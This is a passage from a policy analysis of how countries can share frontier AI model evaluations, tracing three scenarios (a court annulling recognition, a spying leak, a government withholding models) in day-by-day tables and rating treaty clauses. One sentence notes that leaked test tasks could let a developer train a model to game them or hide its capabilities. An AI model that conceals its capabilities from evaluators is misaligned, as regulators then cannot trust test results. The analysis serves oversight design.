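If country A leaves an agreement with several members, country B can still use reports from countries C and D, because treaties with many members usually continue when one withdraws. A single agreement is also simpler, since the International Network's ten members would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later.

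Adding members slows negotiations, and each member has to trust the weakest evaluator in the group. A bigger problem is that they may all depend on models from one country. If that country is A, C and D lose access on the same day as B.

### The worked case: a court annuls recognition

Suppose the agreement contains all these clauses, and B has approved M for sale with its filters on. A's report on M is 30 days old when each shock begins, so it can support the approval until day 60. A newer version, M2, is due to go on sale in B on day 20.

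In the first case, a consumer group persuades a court that B's regulator had no right to accept the results of A's evaluator automatically.

| Day | What happens | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The court annuls B's recognition of A's evaluator | M's approval, and A's report as ordinary evidence |
| 1 | The regulator begins its own short test of M2 | M's approval |
| 20 | M2's launch date passes while the test continues | M's approval; M2 has to wait |
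| 34 | The regulator approves M2, using its own test and A's report | The approvals of M and M2 |
| 60 | The regulator repeats part of M's test and gets a similar score | M's approval, until day 150 |

M2 launches two weeks late. The statute prevents a longer delay by letting the regulator read A's report even without formal recognition. M stays on sale because the regulator gave its own reasons for approving it. If the regulator had written only that A had tested M, the consumer group could probably have had the approval overturned too.

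The result would be much worse if the court struck down the statute itself. B would then have to assess both models without A's report, which might take its small test team months.

### The worked case: an intelligence agency has read the files

In the second case, a newspaper reveals that A's intelligence agency has copied files from A's evaluator. The files include transcripts of M's tests, notes by B's visiting experts and some private test tasks that B designed.

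| Day | What happens | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B stops sending files to A and gives 90 days' notice that it will suspend the hacking annex | All results and approvals |
| 3 | A's evaluator tells B which files the agency opened | All results and approvals |
| 14 | B's experts check M's transcripts against the digital fingerprint and find no changes | M's result |
| 20 | B accepts A's results on M2 except those from the exposed tasks | M's approval; M2 has to wait for new tasks |
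| 34 | B finishes testing M2 on new tasks and approves it | The approvals of M and M2 |
| 60 | B repeats part of M's test itself | M's approval, until day 150 |
| 90 | A has not limited the agency's access, so B suspends the hacking annex | The other annexes, and approvals already given |

Spying on a test result doesn't make it wrong, so B has no technical reason to reject M's result. Exposed test tasks are a problem, though, because someone could pass them to M2's developer, which could train M2 to do well on them or to hide what it can do.

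B's government might still want to cancel everything on the first day. The separate annexes and the power to stop sending files let ministers announce a firm response without affecting the other tests. But these clauses cannot stop people in B from suing if the transcripts contain their personal data.

### The worked case: a new government stops the sharing

In the third case, a new government in A ignores the notice period and orders its developers and its evaluator to stop giving models and reports to foreigners.

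| Day | What happens | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect | M's approval, and the report B already holds |
| 1 | B asks the other members about M2, but none has tested it | Reports from other members on other models |
| 20 | M2's launch date passes without a report, so it cannot go on sale in B | M's approval |
| 60 | A's report on M is three months old, and B can test only the public version | M's approval, if B accepts weaker evidence |
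| 90 | The order remains in force | Other members' reports, and B's tests of models it can download |

If A's government relented after 17 days, as Washington reportedly did with Britain in October 2026, B would lose nothing on M. But B would have only three days left to assess M2 before its planned launch, so the launch would probably be delayed.

On day 60, B must either leave M on sale or withdraw it because nobody can repeat the full test. If M has not changed, B can reasonably leave it on sale with its filters on for a few more months. The case for this weakens over time, because attackers may find better ways to use M, and B's evaluators cannot try them without an unfiltered copy.

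### Who controls access to the models

The third case raises the hardest objection to any agreement of this kind. A government that controls access to the models can stop foreign tests of new ones whenever it likes, and no clause can make it comply. B could complain of a breach but would still have no model to test. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but that funding did not get it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Good relations between leaders may not help much either, since the White House's request to withhold other models became public two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

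Trager and colleagues would use access to markets as leverage. If M2 cannot be sold in B without a test, its developer has a reason to lobby A's government. The pressure would be greater if several large markets had the same rule. In the strictest version of their plan, a country could be certified only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified countries, so enforcement would happen by default. They concede that if a key country left, it could set off a chain of events that weakened or ended such an agreement.

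This leverage has limits. A might regard M2 as a security asset and accept the lost sales, or it might retaliate with tariffs. B would also hurt itself, because its hospitals and banks would go without a model that could help them find flaws in their software. A small country acting alone would have little influence over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

Developers could also leave a sealed, unfiltered copy of each model in B before launch, where A could not easily recall it. But A could forbid the deposit, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company in 2025 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. With security that weak, few developers would agree to store their most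 valuable product in ten countries.

B can at least prepare for a refusal. Its law should specify in advance what happens to a model that nobody B trusts has tested, including which uses B may allow and for how long. An existing rule that applies to developers from every country is easier to defend than a ban announced during a dispute. B should also make full use of models with downloadable weights, which it can test without permission. Testing them can give B's evaluators practice and an early view of dangers that are about to spread, but it can't show what M2 can do, because these models are some months behind the best closed ones.

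### How much each clause helps

These ratings are judgments based on the precedents and the worked case. "Published" means that an AI governance proposal contains the clause or something close to it.

| Clause | Court ruling | Surveillance dispute | New government | Order to withhold models | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a domestic statute | Strong | Little | Some | None | Memorandum published; statute inferred |
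| Accept results, keep the decision | Strong | Some | Some | None | Published |
| Functions instead of named agencies | Some | Little | Some | None | Inferred |
| Separate annexes by risk | Some | Strong | Some | None | Inferred |
| Regular competence checks | Some | Little | Some | None | Published, for whole countries |
| Yearly review without expiry | Some | Little | Some | None | Inferred |
| Safeguard clause | Little | Strong | Some | None | Inferred |
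| Notice before suspension | None | Some | Some | Little | Inferred |
| Past results stay valid | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Inferred |
| Fallback kept in use | Strong | Strong | Some | Little | Inferred |
| On-site review | Some | Strong | Little | None | Published |
| More than two parties | Little | Some | Strong | Little | Published |
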